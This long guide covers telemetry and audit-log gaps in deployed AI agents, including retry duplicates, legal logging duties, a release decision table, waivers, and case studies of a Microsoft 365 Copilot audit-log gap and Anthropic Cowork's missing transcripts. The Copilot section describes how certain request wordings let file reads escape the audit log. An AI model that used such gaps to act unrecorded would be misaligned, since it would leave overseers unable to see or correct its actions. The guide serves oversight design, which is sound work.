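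Blind retries can cause many duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested an agent that retried failed calls without checking whether they had worked. In the simulation, 35% of calls timed out after reaching the server, and there were other faults as well. The agent produced duplicate effects in 76% of its invoice runs, yet 96% of those runs ended with the invoice in the correct state. A test that looks only at the final state would miss most of the duplicates, so the shop has to count entries in the payment ledger.

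When the software checked the outcome before retrying, duplicates fell to 20%. The figures come from only 25 runs each. They show the effect of a particular retry rule under heavy faults, not how often the shop's agent would pay twice.

A system can prevent duplicate actions and still be unable to determine whether an action happened. A common safeguard against duplicates is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Xu crashed an agent runtime just after an action took effect, or sent the same request twice. Simpler versions of the runtime without this protection repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did. But when Xu switched off the step that queries the receiving system for the outcome, the runtime could not determine after any of the 100 crashes whether the action had happened, even though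 none caused a duplicate. The shop's timeout test should therefore check both the number of payments and whether the trace receives an outcome.

Retries also need more than one kind of test. In the test suite of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, but a retry after a permission error always fails. The shop can set up both situations and check that the trace shows each attempt.

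Staff also have to confirm that each fault occurred. If the shop's 20 timeouts had never happened, staff would have been examining 20 more ordinary refunds. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the injected faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. In the rest, the agent never called the tool that the researchers had chosen to break, so the study excluded those trials. Xu had to set aside 500 trials on each operating system because his test program had kept no proof that replies had been lost or delayed. He then ran a second set that recorded this proof.

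*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a free tool that records an agent's real tool responses and repeats the run with one of 12 kinds of fault. A team can use it to check whether a repair changes the agent's behaviour. But when a call matches the original run, the tool reuses the stored response, which creates no new entry in the payment ledger. The shop still needs requests that reach the payment service to test whether the two records agree.

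Stopping the collector tests whether anyone notices that records are no longer arriving. Microsoft detected its September 2024 logging failure three days after it began, and engineers took another two weeks to put a partial workaround in place. Microsoft could not recover some of the data. During the seeded test, the shop can stop its collector for an hour, keep making refunds, and measure how long an alert takes to reach a person. It should then restart the collector and check whether records of that hour's refunds ever appear.

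### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log

A test can also pass because its requests are too similar. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a feature that relied on the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records include references to the files it accessed to answer a user, but Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording a reference to it.

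Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives Korman's account. Whether the audit log was incomplete depended on how the user asked for the answer, and once Korman found the pattern, he could reproduce the gap at will. An employee could have used it to read confidential files undetected. It could also happen by accident, as it first did to Korman, so some honest users had probably left incomplete records.

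Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the log still contained an event for the conversation but not the file's name, although Korman describes the log as empty. A test that only counted events would have passed. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the file access was covered but not recoverable.

The problem was already at least a year old. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. Korman learned of this only after discovering the problem himself.

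He reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's system still showed that engineers were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.

Korman then asked whether Microsoft would issue a CVE number, which identifies a security flaw in a public catalogue. Microsoft replied that it issued them only when customers had to act. That contradicted Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft answered that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". On a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

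Korman accepts that withholding the number was consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he disagrees with the policy. The replies he quotes are the main source for Microsoft's position on this case. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* describes the whole case as an allegation and lists his article as its only report. But the independent retest by Office 365 IT Pros supports his claim that the fault was real and that Microsoft fixed it.

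Korman has the better argument about whether to tell customers. Microsoft was right that nobody had to install anything, but the fix could not restore file names to old records. A hospital or a company in a lawsuit might still rely on those records to show who had read a file. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in its 2024 post, also recommend disclosure if a flaw requires a "risk assessment" by anyone other than the supplier. Customers needed to know about the gap to make that assessment.

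Korman does not identify the cause, but the pattern suggests that the file reference depended partly on the form of Copilot's answer. The software that opens a file should log the access when it happens, whatever the model says afterwards. Likewise, the shop's database query should record an order lookup even if the agent's reply never mentions the order.

Seeded tests can catch this kind of fault if the requests vary. The shop could split its 300 seeded lookups across 20 wordings, with 15 trials each, including requests for a short answer, a table or a reply in another language. If one wording always loses the order number, all 15 of its trials will fail, whereas 300 trials with the standard wording would all have passed.

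A repair should be measured the same way. Office 365 IT Pros checked Microsoft's fix with one request. That was reasonable because Korman could trigger the fault whenever he liked, but it did not test other wordings. One check is even less reliable when a fault is intermittent. In Copilot Studio, all four kinds of event that had been missing appeared when Datadog retested them in October 2025. By November, two had stopped appearing reliably, and in March 2026 Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the problem. An event that reaches the log only half the time has a 50% chance of passing one check, but only a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

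## Decide: block, restrict or ship

Seeded tests and a short pilot give the team a list of gaps and a rough size for each. For every path on the list, the team can ship with the gap, restrict the path so that the gap matters less, or block the release until someone closes the gap. Four questions settle most cases, in this order:

1. Does a law already require the record?
2. What is the highest effect class the path can reach?
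3. Is there an independent record, and does anyone compare it with the traces?
4. Can the team remove the path, cap it or put it behind human approval?

The answers apply to one path at a time. If the team can switch off a badly recorded path, the rest of the product can still ship. A gap therefore blocks the whole release only when the product cannot work without the affected path.

No standard defines when a telemetry gap should block a release, restrict it or let it ship. Rao and colleagues describe best practices for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent", so the decision table below is a reasoned proposal that teams can challenge.

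### When the law decides

The team must keep any record that a law requires, even if the path is harmless. The EU AI Act requires such records for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

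Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

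The Act is much less specific about what the logs should contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's own monitoring. It lists minimum fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, where the log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

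*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It attributes many serious failures to unclear delegation or to oversight that nobody exercised, and such logs do not show either. This is an interpretation of the Act, and no regulator can enforce it until Article 12 applies.

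That date has moved. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, its official database of law. The regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but postponed all three:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

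A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Relying on this exemption is risky because agents change often, and a new tool or model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

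The shop's support agent is not a high-risk system, so these articles do not apply to it. If the shop also used the agent to screen job applicants, it could release that feature today without breaching Article 12. It would have to close any gap in the required logs by December 2027. A team that deletes its traces after 30 days would also have to keep them longer.

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, already imposes a duty on healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. According to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, they must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that contains or uses electronic health information. The rule doesn't specify fields, a sampling rate or a minimum number of records, but it does require somebody to examine the activity, so a log that nobody reads would fall short.

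The same section requires a unique name or number for each user, and its access rule covers software programs as well as people. An agent that shares a service account with other scripts makes both requirements harder to meet.

Healthcare teams should not wait for a clearer rule. The US health department has moved its target date for finishing an overhaul of the HIPAA security requirements from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects the final rule to include only some of the proposals.

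The HIPAA duty can change the release decision even for a path near the bottom of the effect scale. Suppose the shop were a pharmacy and its order lookups displayed prescriptions. With 10% sampling, about 36,000 of the 40,000 monthly lookups would have no trace. The pharmacy could still sample its traces if the database logged every access under the agent's own account and someone reviewed that log, because the rule covers the system's activity and doesn't specify traces. If the database could not log reads, the pharmacy would have to delay releasing the lookups.

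Privacy law can also limit what a company keeps. EU data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, and may require the team to delete a customer's conversation sooner.

### The decision table

If no law settles the matter, the team looks up the path's effect class in its inventory. The class determines how much other evidence the team needs before it can accept a gap.

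An independent record counts as evidence only if it includes every action on the path, shows what happened and is something the agent can't alter. For irreversible actions, a person or program must also regularly compare the record with the traces. If nobody checks a payment ledger until someone complains, it will help the investigator, but a double payment will go unnoticed until then.

The three ways to restrict a path have different strengths:

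- **Removal** leaves no action to record, so it works for every class.
- **A cap** limits the loss from each action, provided that ordinary code enforces it. The team should also limit the number of actions, because the total loss is the cap multiplied by the count.
- **Human approval** can stop a wrong action, but it happens too early to show whether the action succeeded. A manager who approves a refund doesn't learn that the payment call later timed out.

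Approval also works better for rare actions. O'Reilly's *Introduction* to Google's book on running large services warns that people become tired and inattentive when a task is highly repetitive. The shop would need about 100 refund approvals a day, compared with 20 role approvals a month.

Together, these considerations produce the following table:

| Highest class the path can reach | Ship with a known gap if | Otherwise |
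|---|---|---|
| Text only or read | No law requires the missing record | Add the record the law requires |
| Reversible change | The changed system keeps a history that the agent cannot delete | Let the agent write drafts for staff to save |
| Irreversible or external change | Code caps each action, and someone regularly compares the traces with a complete independent record | Keep the path switched off until both are true |
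| Permission change | Never | Remove the path or block the release |

"Never" in the last row refers to known gaps. A path that has passed a thorough seeded test has no known gap and can ship, even though no test can prove that telemetry will capture every future role grant.

The table contains no coverage percentage because a gap of the same size can be harmless on one path and serious on another. *AI-Native Observability, Inventory Coverage, and Detection-Ready Telemetry*, a chapter by agent-axiom in an online guide to agent systems, by contrast proposes a release check that requires at least 95% trace coverage overall and 100% for high-risk actions. It also lists ten conditions that block release, including approvals with no link to a trace.

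The 100% rule for high-risk actions agrees with the last row of the table. If the 95% rule applies to individual actions, the shop would fail it because of lookups it chose to discard, since sampling by effect class keeps traces for about 17% of its actions. According to the guide, the exact numbers matter less than having an explicit check. Such a check can drift from the written policy, as in the guide's sample code, which never tests whether approvals link to traces.

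### Why permission changes are different

The loss from an unrecorded refund has a limit. If the traces miss u refunds and code caps each one at c dollars, then

loss ≤ u × c.

For example, 30 missing refunds could cost the shop at most 30 × $200 = $6,000. The shop can calculate this without knowing what happened to any of them.

A wrong role grant gives someone the power to take further actions. Suppose the recipient can take a actions a day, each worth up to k dollars, and keeps the role for T days before anyone notices:

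loss ≤ a × k × T.

Suppose the agent wrongly gives a temporary worker the refund tool, and the worker sends ten $200 refunds a day to friends. The loss is $2,000 if an alert reaches a manager after one day, but $180,000 if nobody notices until a review of staff roles 90 days later. The larger loss equals the amount the agent refunds in a month.

The missing record affects T, because nothing prompts staff to look. The grant itself can change the other two values. If the new role includes the right to edit the refund cap, k is no longer $200, and the shop can't calculate a limit in advance.

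An unrecorded grant can also make the ranking of other paths wrong. Suppose the shop's lookup tool runs database queries that the model writes. Only the permissions on the agent's account stop those queries from changing the database. If an unrecorded grant gives that account write access, the tool can alter or delete orders, but the inventory will still list it as a read. The shop will keep discarding 90% of the lookup traces, including most of those that could show the damage.

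*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the underlying difficulty. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever open a particular file, someone has to check O'Hara's current access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on, and a single missing grant can leave this series of checks incomplete.

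They also advised that if a system stores the result of an authority check, it must update that result whenever the authority changes. A release decision is a stored result of this kind. The shop decides once that it can sample lookups and relies on that decision for months, so it has to know about any permission change that would alter the decision.

Removing the path adds very little work for the shop, though there are reasonable objections to treating all permission changes this strictly, since most role grants are probably trivial. If a manager needs five minutes to make each grant by hand, 20 grants a month take 100 minutes. Manual grants would take far more time at a company whose agent made thousands a day, so that company would have a better reason to finish the telemetry before release.

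Some irreversible actions can also be worse than most grants. For example, an agent could email the entire customer list to a stranger, and that loss has no natural limit. The table requires a cap on such actions. An email tool that can send any data to any address has no cap, so it stays switched off.

The role service's audit log is a weaker substitute for complete grant traces than the payment ledger is for complete refund traces, because more harm can happen before the records are compared. The loss from a wrong refund is still at most $200 if it is found a day late. In that day, someone with a wrong role can use it many times and, if the role allows it, give access to others, who may keep that access after the first role is revoked.

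A team could reduce this risk by having the role service suspend any grant that lacks a matching approval. If the service also recorded who authorised each grant, under which policy and with which credential, that would close the gap and the team could ship the path.

### Verdicts for the support agent

The shop can now decide on each of its five main paths:

| Path | Actions a month | What is missing | Verdict |
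|---|---:|---|---|
| Order lookup | 40,000 | About 36,000 traces, because of 10% sampling | Ship, unless a law requires a full access record |
| Ticket note | 8,000 | About 7,200 traces, for the same reason | Ship |
| Refund | 3,000 | The outcome of 45 refunds that time out | Wait |
| Code run | 1,000 | Network addresses and file writes | Remove network access, or block |
| Role grant | 20 | Authoriser, policy version and credential | Remove, or block |

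**Order lookups** don't change any data, so there is nothing to repair if a trace is missing. The shop should still check whether a law or contract requires it to log access to customers' personal data. If so, the database's access log is a better place to record that access than the traces.

**Ticket notes** can ship because the ticket system keeps its own history, as long as the agent's account cannot delete that history and saving a note doesn't send an email.

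**Refunds** are the closest decision. Suppose 1.5% of them time out, leaving 45 a month with no known outcome in the traces. Those are worth about $2,700 at the average refund of $60, and at most $9,000 at the $200 cap. The $9,000 limit assumes that each refund is wrong by no more than one payment, so the software must not retry without an idempotency key.

The shop could probably afford that loss, but it should still wait because the payment ledger already contains the missing outcomes and the repair is small. After each timeout, a program has to query the payment service for the outcome and add it to the trace. Until that program works, the agent may tell 45 customers a month that their money is on its way without confirmation that it is. If the repair took six months, the shop would have a better case for releasing refunds with a lower cap and a waiver.

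While the refund path is off, the agent can prepare each refund for a staff member to issue. At two minutes each, 3,000 refunds a month would take 100 hours, so the shop has good reason to finish the repair quickly.

**Code runs** fall under the last row of the decision table because scripts can reach the role service through the network. If the shop installs the common software packages in advance, disconnects the sandbox from the network, and makes the folder containing the refund cap read-only, the sandbox becomes a read path and can ship. If the agent can't do its job without the network, the release has to wait until the sandbox's host records every connection and file write and the shop has tested that record.

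Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege supports this choice. A program should have only the access its job requires, partly because this leaves fewer programs to audit. Disconnecting the sandbox and protecting the folder remove 1,000 monthly actions from the list of possible permission changes, and the shop doesn't have to build any telemetry.

Managers go back to making **role grants** themselves in the role service, though the agent can still draft requests. This is safer than letting the agent make the grant after a manager clicks an approval button. The click records what the manager approved, but the incomplete trace doesn't show what the agent then sent to the role service.

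The inventory also contained two smaller paths. Memory writes can ship if the memory store keeps old versions that the agent cannot delete. Replies can ship once the chat window stops fetching images from URLs the model writes.

With these restrictions, paths that account for 49,000 of the 52,020 monthly actions, or 94%, can go live on release day.

### The objection that logs prevent nothing

An engineer under pressure to release may point out that a log entry would not have stopped a wrong refund or grant. They may argue that holding a release for missing telemetry delays a useful product without making mistakes less likely.

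This is mostly true of the mistake itself, but the harm it causes also depends on what happens next. The *Introduction* to Google's book explains that Google measures reliability by the time between failures and the time needed to repair them. Telemetry does little to lengthen the time between failures, but it can affect their detection, scope and repair.

**Detection time** improves only if something acts on the record. The same *Introduction* distinguishes alerts, which need immediate action, from logs, which nobody reads until something else prompts them to. A team that blocks a release to add a log but never checks the log won't discover a wrong role grant any sooner. In the earlier example, the loss falls from 90 days' worth to one day's only if the grant triggers an alert.

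**Scope** improves even if nobody reads the log until later. Suppose the shop publishes the wrong refund policy for a week, and the agent overpays some of the 700 customers it refunds in that time. If each trace contains the policy version, staff can find the affected refunds in minutes with a search. Otherwise, they have to read all 700 conversations, which takes about 58 hours at five minutes each.

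**Repair** is possible for some effects but not others. The shop can correct an underpayment if it knows the customer and the amount. It cannot recall data that a script has sent to a stranger, although it could use a record to identify which customers to warn.

The objection is therefore right about text-only paths and most reads, which leave little to repair. It is also right that prevention is better where possible. Disconnecting the sandbox protects the shop more than a perfect log of its connections would. But the shop can't prevent every wrong refund unless it stops issuing refunds, so it needs a way to find and correct the wrong ones.

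### The case for checking every access

Some security engineers would find the decision table too permissive. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation holds that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". By that standard, a team that doesn't know what happened in 36,000 lookups a month may seem to have lost control of its system.

But the principle concerns checks, and a system can check an action without keeping a detailed record of it. The database can verify on every lookup that the agent's account may read the order, even if the shop later discards the trace. The shop must run its authority checks on every action, even if it keeps only a sample of its traces. The decision table assumes that those checks work. An agent whose refund cap applied to only nine refunds in ten would be unfit for release even with perfect telemetry.

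Saltzer and Schroeder also had reservations about relying on records. They discussed "compromise recording", in which a system reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the damage will be obvious to the next user. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the system's records of it.

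This is a good argument against accepting the agent's own log as a substitute for a control. It is a weaker argument against accepting a record in another system, such as the payment service's ledger, which an attacker who controls the agent cannot edit. The table therefore requires an independent record for irreversible actions. For permission changes, even an independent record is not an acceptable substitute.

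Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a sign of possible trouble that called for careful review, but they did not consider the principles absolute rules. By the same reasoning, a team can ship a path with a gap if someone has examined the gap and can explain why it is acceptable.

### The case for small releases instead of gates

Reliability engineers, by contrast, often distrust release gates, the checks software must pass before it goes live, because developers learn to get round them. Google's *Introduction* says that launch reviews tend to gain a new check after every outage, whether or not the check is useful. Development teams respond by calling their launches "flag flips" or "incremental updates", or by dividing a product so that fewer features need a review.

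Google's alternative is to release changes gradually, detect problems quickly and reverse bad changes. The *Introduction* attributes about 70% of outages to changes in live systems, so limiting how many users receive a bad change can prevent a lot of harm.

An error budget determines how fast a team can release. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the team first agrees on a target, such as answering 99.999% of requests successfully each quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the budget. If one problem causes 0.0002% of requests to fail, it uses a fifth of the budget. Releases continue while budget remains and pause when it runs out.

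Research on software delivery supports part of this case. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows delivery, and that DORA found no evidence linking more formal external review to fewer failed changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not associated with better availability or fewer failures. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, Britain's financial regulator also found that frequent releases were among the main contributors to successful changes.

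These are correlations, and they concern boards that review changes of every kind. They are good evidence against making a committee approve each new ticket template, but much weaker evidence against an automated check that stops one release because the agent can grant roles without a complete record. Wrong grants may also never appear in figures for failed changes, because they don't cause outages.

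An error budget would be a poor rule for missing telemetry because it counts every action equally. If the shop aimed to record 99.9% of its 52,020 monthly actions, losing all 20 role grants would use less than half of the budget. *Embracing Risk* describes the same problem in Google's services. It contrasts profile pictures that sometimes fail to load with a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, and says that taking the whole service down is appropriate for the second.

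The budget also depends on accurate measurement. Google describes its monitoring system as the neutral party that measures whether a service has met its target. If the monitoring misses refunds with unknown outcomes, they never count against the budget, and releases continue despite them.

Small releases have a similar weakness with rare actions. Suppose the shop gives the agent 1% of its work for a month. It will make about 30 refunds, enough to expose a common fault. But the chance of seeing even one role grant is only

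1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18.

The trial would probably end without testing the most dangerous path. Rolling back the software would not recover a payment or undo what someone had done with a role they should not have had.

For the other paths, gradual release works well with the decision table. Once the refund repair is ready, the shop can start with 1% of refunds, compare them with the payment ledger each day and expand while the two records agree. Google's method also stops releases when the error budget is used up. *Embracing Risk* notes that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch, and the same is true of a rule about telemetry.

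### Production readiness reviews

Software companies already make decisions based on whether telemetry is missing. At Google, a reliability team conducts a production readiness review before it agrees to run a service. The example checks in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* include whether the service reports errors to central logging and whether its developers have instrumented every request failure that users can see. If the service falls short, the developers and the reliability team agree on improvements before the reliability team takes over.

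Other organisations have adopted the idea. An engineer writing for USENIX, a computing association, describes using these reviews, which usually cover subjects such as observability and security, to share expertise with as many development teams as possible.

The precedent applies only in part, because Google's basic review usually concerns a service that has already launched. If the service fails the review, its developers keep running it themselves, and customers may notice no difference. An agent that can grant roles needs the review before its first live action, because the specialists cannot recover records that nobody made.

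Such reviews also became a burden at Google. Each one occupied two or three engineers and typically lasted two or three quarters, and teams waited months for a review to begin. Services also built almost identical logging code separately. Google responded by involving its reliability engineers earlier and by providing shared software with the approved features built in.

The shop can do this on a smaller scale by routing every tool call through one shared function that writes the required fields. New tools then get telemetry automatically, and the release check can focus on paths that bypass the function, such as scripts in the sandbox. If the function rejects any tool that has no effect class, nobody can add a new way to grant roles by calling it an incremental update.

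## Shipping with a known gap: restrictions, waivers and repayment

A team that ships a path with a known gap has to decide when the gap will close and who may use the path until then. Anthropic had to make both decisions for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Companies could use Cowork from early 2026 but could not retrieve transcripts of its sessions until August.

### Cowork's missing audit trail

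Anthropic opened Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for subscribers to one of its individual plans, according to its *Release notes*. By February, organisations could enable it too. Once a user connected a folder, Cowork could read, change and permanently delete the files in it.

Anthropic already gave organisations three kinds of record for ordinary chats, but none of them included Cowork activity. Audit logs list events such as sign-ins, the Compliance API lets a customer's software retrieve activity and content, and data exports are bulk copies. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), in a copy archived on 27 March, told customers who needed audit trails for compliance, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a February notice to its staff and students, quotes the same instruction, so the warning dates from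 February or earlier.

Customers could export Cowork's events through OpenTelemetry to monitor usage, costs and tool activity, but Anthropic warned on the same March page that this "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes". Conversation histories stayed on users' computers, and administrators could not manage or export them.

The *Release notes* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the later steps:

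| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 April | Cowork becomes generally available on macOS and Windows |
| 7 July | Cowork starts to reach the web and phones, with sessions running in Anthropic's cloud |
| 3 August | The Compliance API returns transcripts of sessions started on the web or a phone, in beta |
| 11 August | The beta adds sessions that run on users' computers |
| 26 August | Both kinds of transcript leave beta |

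Cowork became generally available 124 days before a company could retrieve the transcript of a desktop session. Anthropic strengthened the substitutes for those transcripts in April. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced that exported events would include the files Cowork read or modified and whether a person had approved each action. Administrators could also disable a connector's write tools and, on Enterprise plans, turn Cowork on only for selected teams.

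### What the records still leave out

Enterprise customers can now retrieve the prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results from a Cowork session. For desktop sessions, Anthropic assembles the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. Its *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that such a transcript shows what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Cowork runs a script that deletes 40 files and prints only "done", the transcript will contain the command and the word "done", but it may not contain the names of the files.

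The OpenTelemetry export has different limits, which Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* sets out. Some sessions export only metadata, such as a tool's name, its running time and whether it succeeded:

| Session | Transcript (Enterprise plans only) | OpenTelemetry export (Team and Enterprise plans) |
|---|---|---|
| On a user's computer | Yes | Metadata, plus content if the company turns it on |
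| Started on the web or a phone | Yes | Metadata only |
| Scheduled task in the cloud | Yes, but without the task's name | Metadata only |
| Chat that Claude moves to the cloud | Yes, with the chat, in beta | Metadata only |

For the last three kinds of session, the export can show that a tool changed something without showing which file it changed. An Enterprise customer can check the transcript, but a company on a Team plan can't retrieve transcripts, so it may never find out.

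Several other gaps remain even on Enterprise plans:

- **Earlier sessions.** The Compliance API never lists a desktop session that ended before Anthropic began capturing sessions for that organisation. Capture also requires the customer to have turned the API on.
- **Deleted sessions.** If a user deletes a cloud session, the API stops returning it and nobody can recover its transcript, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. A user can therefore remove evidence unless the company has already copied it.
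- **Sessions without retention.** Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will not retain their data. The API excludes desktop sessions under such an agreement.
- **Audit logs.** The downloadable log still has no Cowork events, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a security vendor's guide updated in September.

A customer can also create a gap by accident. Cloud sessions send no events if the address of the company's collector breaks certain rules, for instance by using an IP address instead of a hostname. Anthropic warns that administrators can still save such an address, and that desktop sessions may send events to it. An administrator who tests the export only on a laptop could therefore see events arrive and wrongly conclude that cloud sessions send them too. A seeded test needs at least one cloud session and one desktop session.

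Software that downloads transcripts can also miss some. If it requests only sessions active since the exact time of its last check, it can permanently skip a session whose final message Anthropic was still indexing during that check. Anthropic recommends having each search cover activity from a few minutes before the previous check, then removing duplicates.

### Was the restriction enough?

Anthropic clearly disclosed the gap in Cowork's audit coverage. Syracuse University acted on the warning by keeping Cowork off for everyone in its Enterprise organisation, calling the missing coverage its "most critical concern". It directed people to ordinary Claude chat, which the audit logs covered. Microsoft did not plan to tell customers that Copilot's audit records had omitted file names, so they had no chance to make a similar decision.

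There was also a reasonable case for releasing Cowork before the audit trail was ready. Waiting until August would have withheld it from many people whose work needed no audit trail. Someone who uses Cowork to tidy a downloads folder, for example, gains little from a central transcript.

But the restriction depended on customers reading a support page and following it. Cowork was on by default, so if a company's administrators missed the page, staff could have used it on regulated data. In March, the only switch applied to the whole organisation, and a company that wanted Cowork for selected teams had to contact Anthropic.

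Even the team-level controls that arrived in April did not match the restriction, which applied to types of work. The same accountant might use Cowork for a lunch rota and for regulated financial records. The company could either turn Cowork off for that accountant or trust them not to use it for regulated work.

Cowork's ability to delete files permanently makes this more serious. Under the decision table, the deletion path needs a cap in code and an independent record that someone regularly compares with the traces. A company could come close to meeting these requirements by connecting only a few folders, keeping their version history on a server that Cowork could not alter, and comparing that history with the exported events. Anthropic's default settings did not require any of these steps.

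Releasing Cowork was defensible, but turning it on by default for organisations was a mistake. If it had been off, an administrator would have had to choose to turn it on, and Anthropic could have shown the warning then. Cowork is now off by default for healthcare customers that have enabled HIPAA, according to the current version of Anthropic's guide. Once such a customer applies the HIPAA configuration for Cowork, no setting can turn on cloud sessions.

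The March page also gave no date for closing the gap, so a customer could not tell whether to wait a month, wait a year or choose another product.

### What a waiver must contain

A waiver is a written, dated permission to release with a known gap. It makes the team state how large the gap is, what will limit the harm and when the permission ends. The shop could write this one for its agent's ticket notes, assuming a release on 11 January 2027:

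| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | The agent adds notes to support tickets, about 8,000 a month |
| Effect class | Reversible change |
| Measured gap | About 7,200 notes a month have no trace, because of 10% sampling |
| Substitute control | The ticket system's history, which the agent's account cannot delete. In a seeded test, it contained all 300 notes |
| Owner | The head of support engineering, by name, with a named deputy |
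| Expiry date | 9 April 2027 |
| Events that cancel it early | The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions, saving a note starts to send an email, or another program starts to act on notes |

The substitute control also needs to be measured. If the shop had just assumed that the history was complete, it would be relying on one untested record to justify gaps in another. Even after 300 clean trials, up to about 80 notes a month could still be missing.

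The history lets staff restore a ticket, but it doesn't show which model or policy version led to a bad note. By the expiry date, the shop will have about 21,600 notes that it can undo but may not be able to explain. The shop can close this gap by storing the run identifier, model version and policy version with each note, without keeping every trace.

The events that cancel the waiver matter because a path's effect class can change while its code stays the same. Suppose another team writes a program that ships a replacement kettle whenever a note contains the words "damage confirmed". Adding a note can now cause an external change, so the waiver's main assumption is false. The other team may not know about the waiver, so the shop's release check should compare the current tools, permissions and note-reading programs against a list saved when the owner signed the waiver.

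A vendor can also weaken a substitute control. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic removed file names and document titles from both new and past events in the Compliance API's Activity Feed. The *Claude Platform release notes* say customers can still look up a name by its identifier with a key that has the right access. A company whose waiver relied on reading names directly from the feed would have had to change its process or cancel the waiver.

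The shop can't write a waiver for role grants, because the decision table never allows a known gap in a permission change.

### Why the debt grows

Consider an agent that makes 2,000 actions a day, slightly more than the shop's, and leaves 3% of them unrecorded. It loses the record of 60 actions a day. After 90 days, the total is

2,000 × 0.03 × 90 = 5,400 actions.

Fixing the telemetry on day 90 recovers none of the actions that have already gone unrecorded. A repair on day 30 would have left 1,800 unrecorded, and a repair on day 180 would leave 10,800. Waiting leaves more actions without a record and may not reduce the engineering work.

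The total grows faster if people use the agent more. If traffic rises 10% in each successive 30-day period, the 90-day total is about 5,960 instead of 5,400. A waiver should give the expected number of lost records as well as the percentage, because the percentage stays at 3% as traffic grows.

Another system's records can reduce the loss, but only while that system keeps them. If the 5,400 actions also appear in a server log that deletes entries after 30 days, staff can recover only the most recent 1,800 on day 90. Healthcare organisations that use Cowork face a similar limit, because Anthropic keeps their captured desktop transcripts for at most 30 days. A compliance team that downloaded them once a quarter would miss about two-thirds, so it should copy them well before they expire.

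Anthropic now advises customers to turn on recording before anyone gets access. *Visibility*, its course lesson for administrators, warns that any delay "leaves gaps in the record that can't be filled in later". Customers who enabled Cowork in the spring could not have followed this advice for session transcripts, because Anthropic did not yet offer them.

### How waivers fail

**Silent renewal** happens when the expiry date passes and the path keeps running. In the example above, a second 90 days would double the loss to 10,800 actions without anyone deciding to accept it. Software should therefore enforce the expiry date, so that on 9 April the shop's agent goes back to drafting notes for staff to save. Saving 8,000 notes a month at 15 seconds each would take about 33 hours, which would give the support team a strong reason to finish the repair or request an extension.

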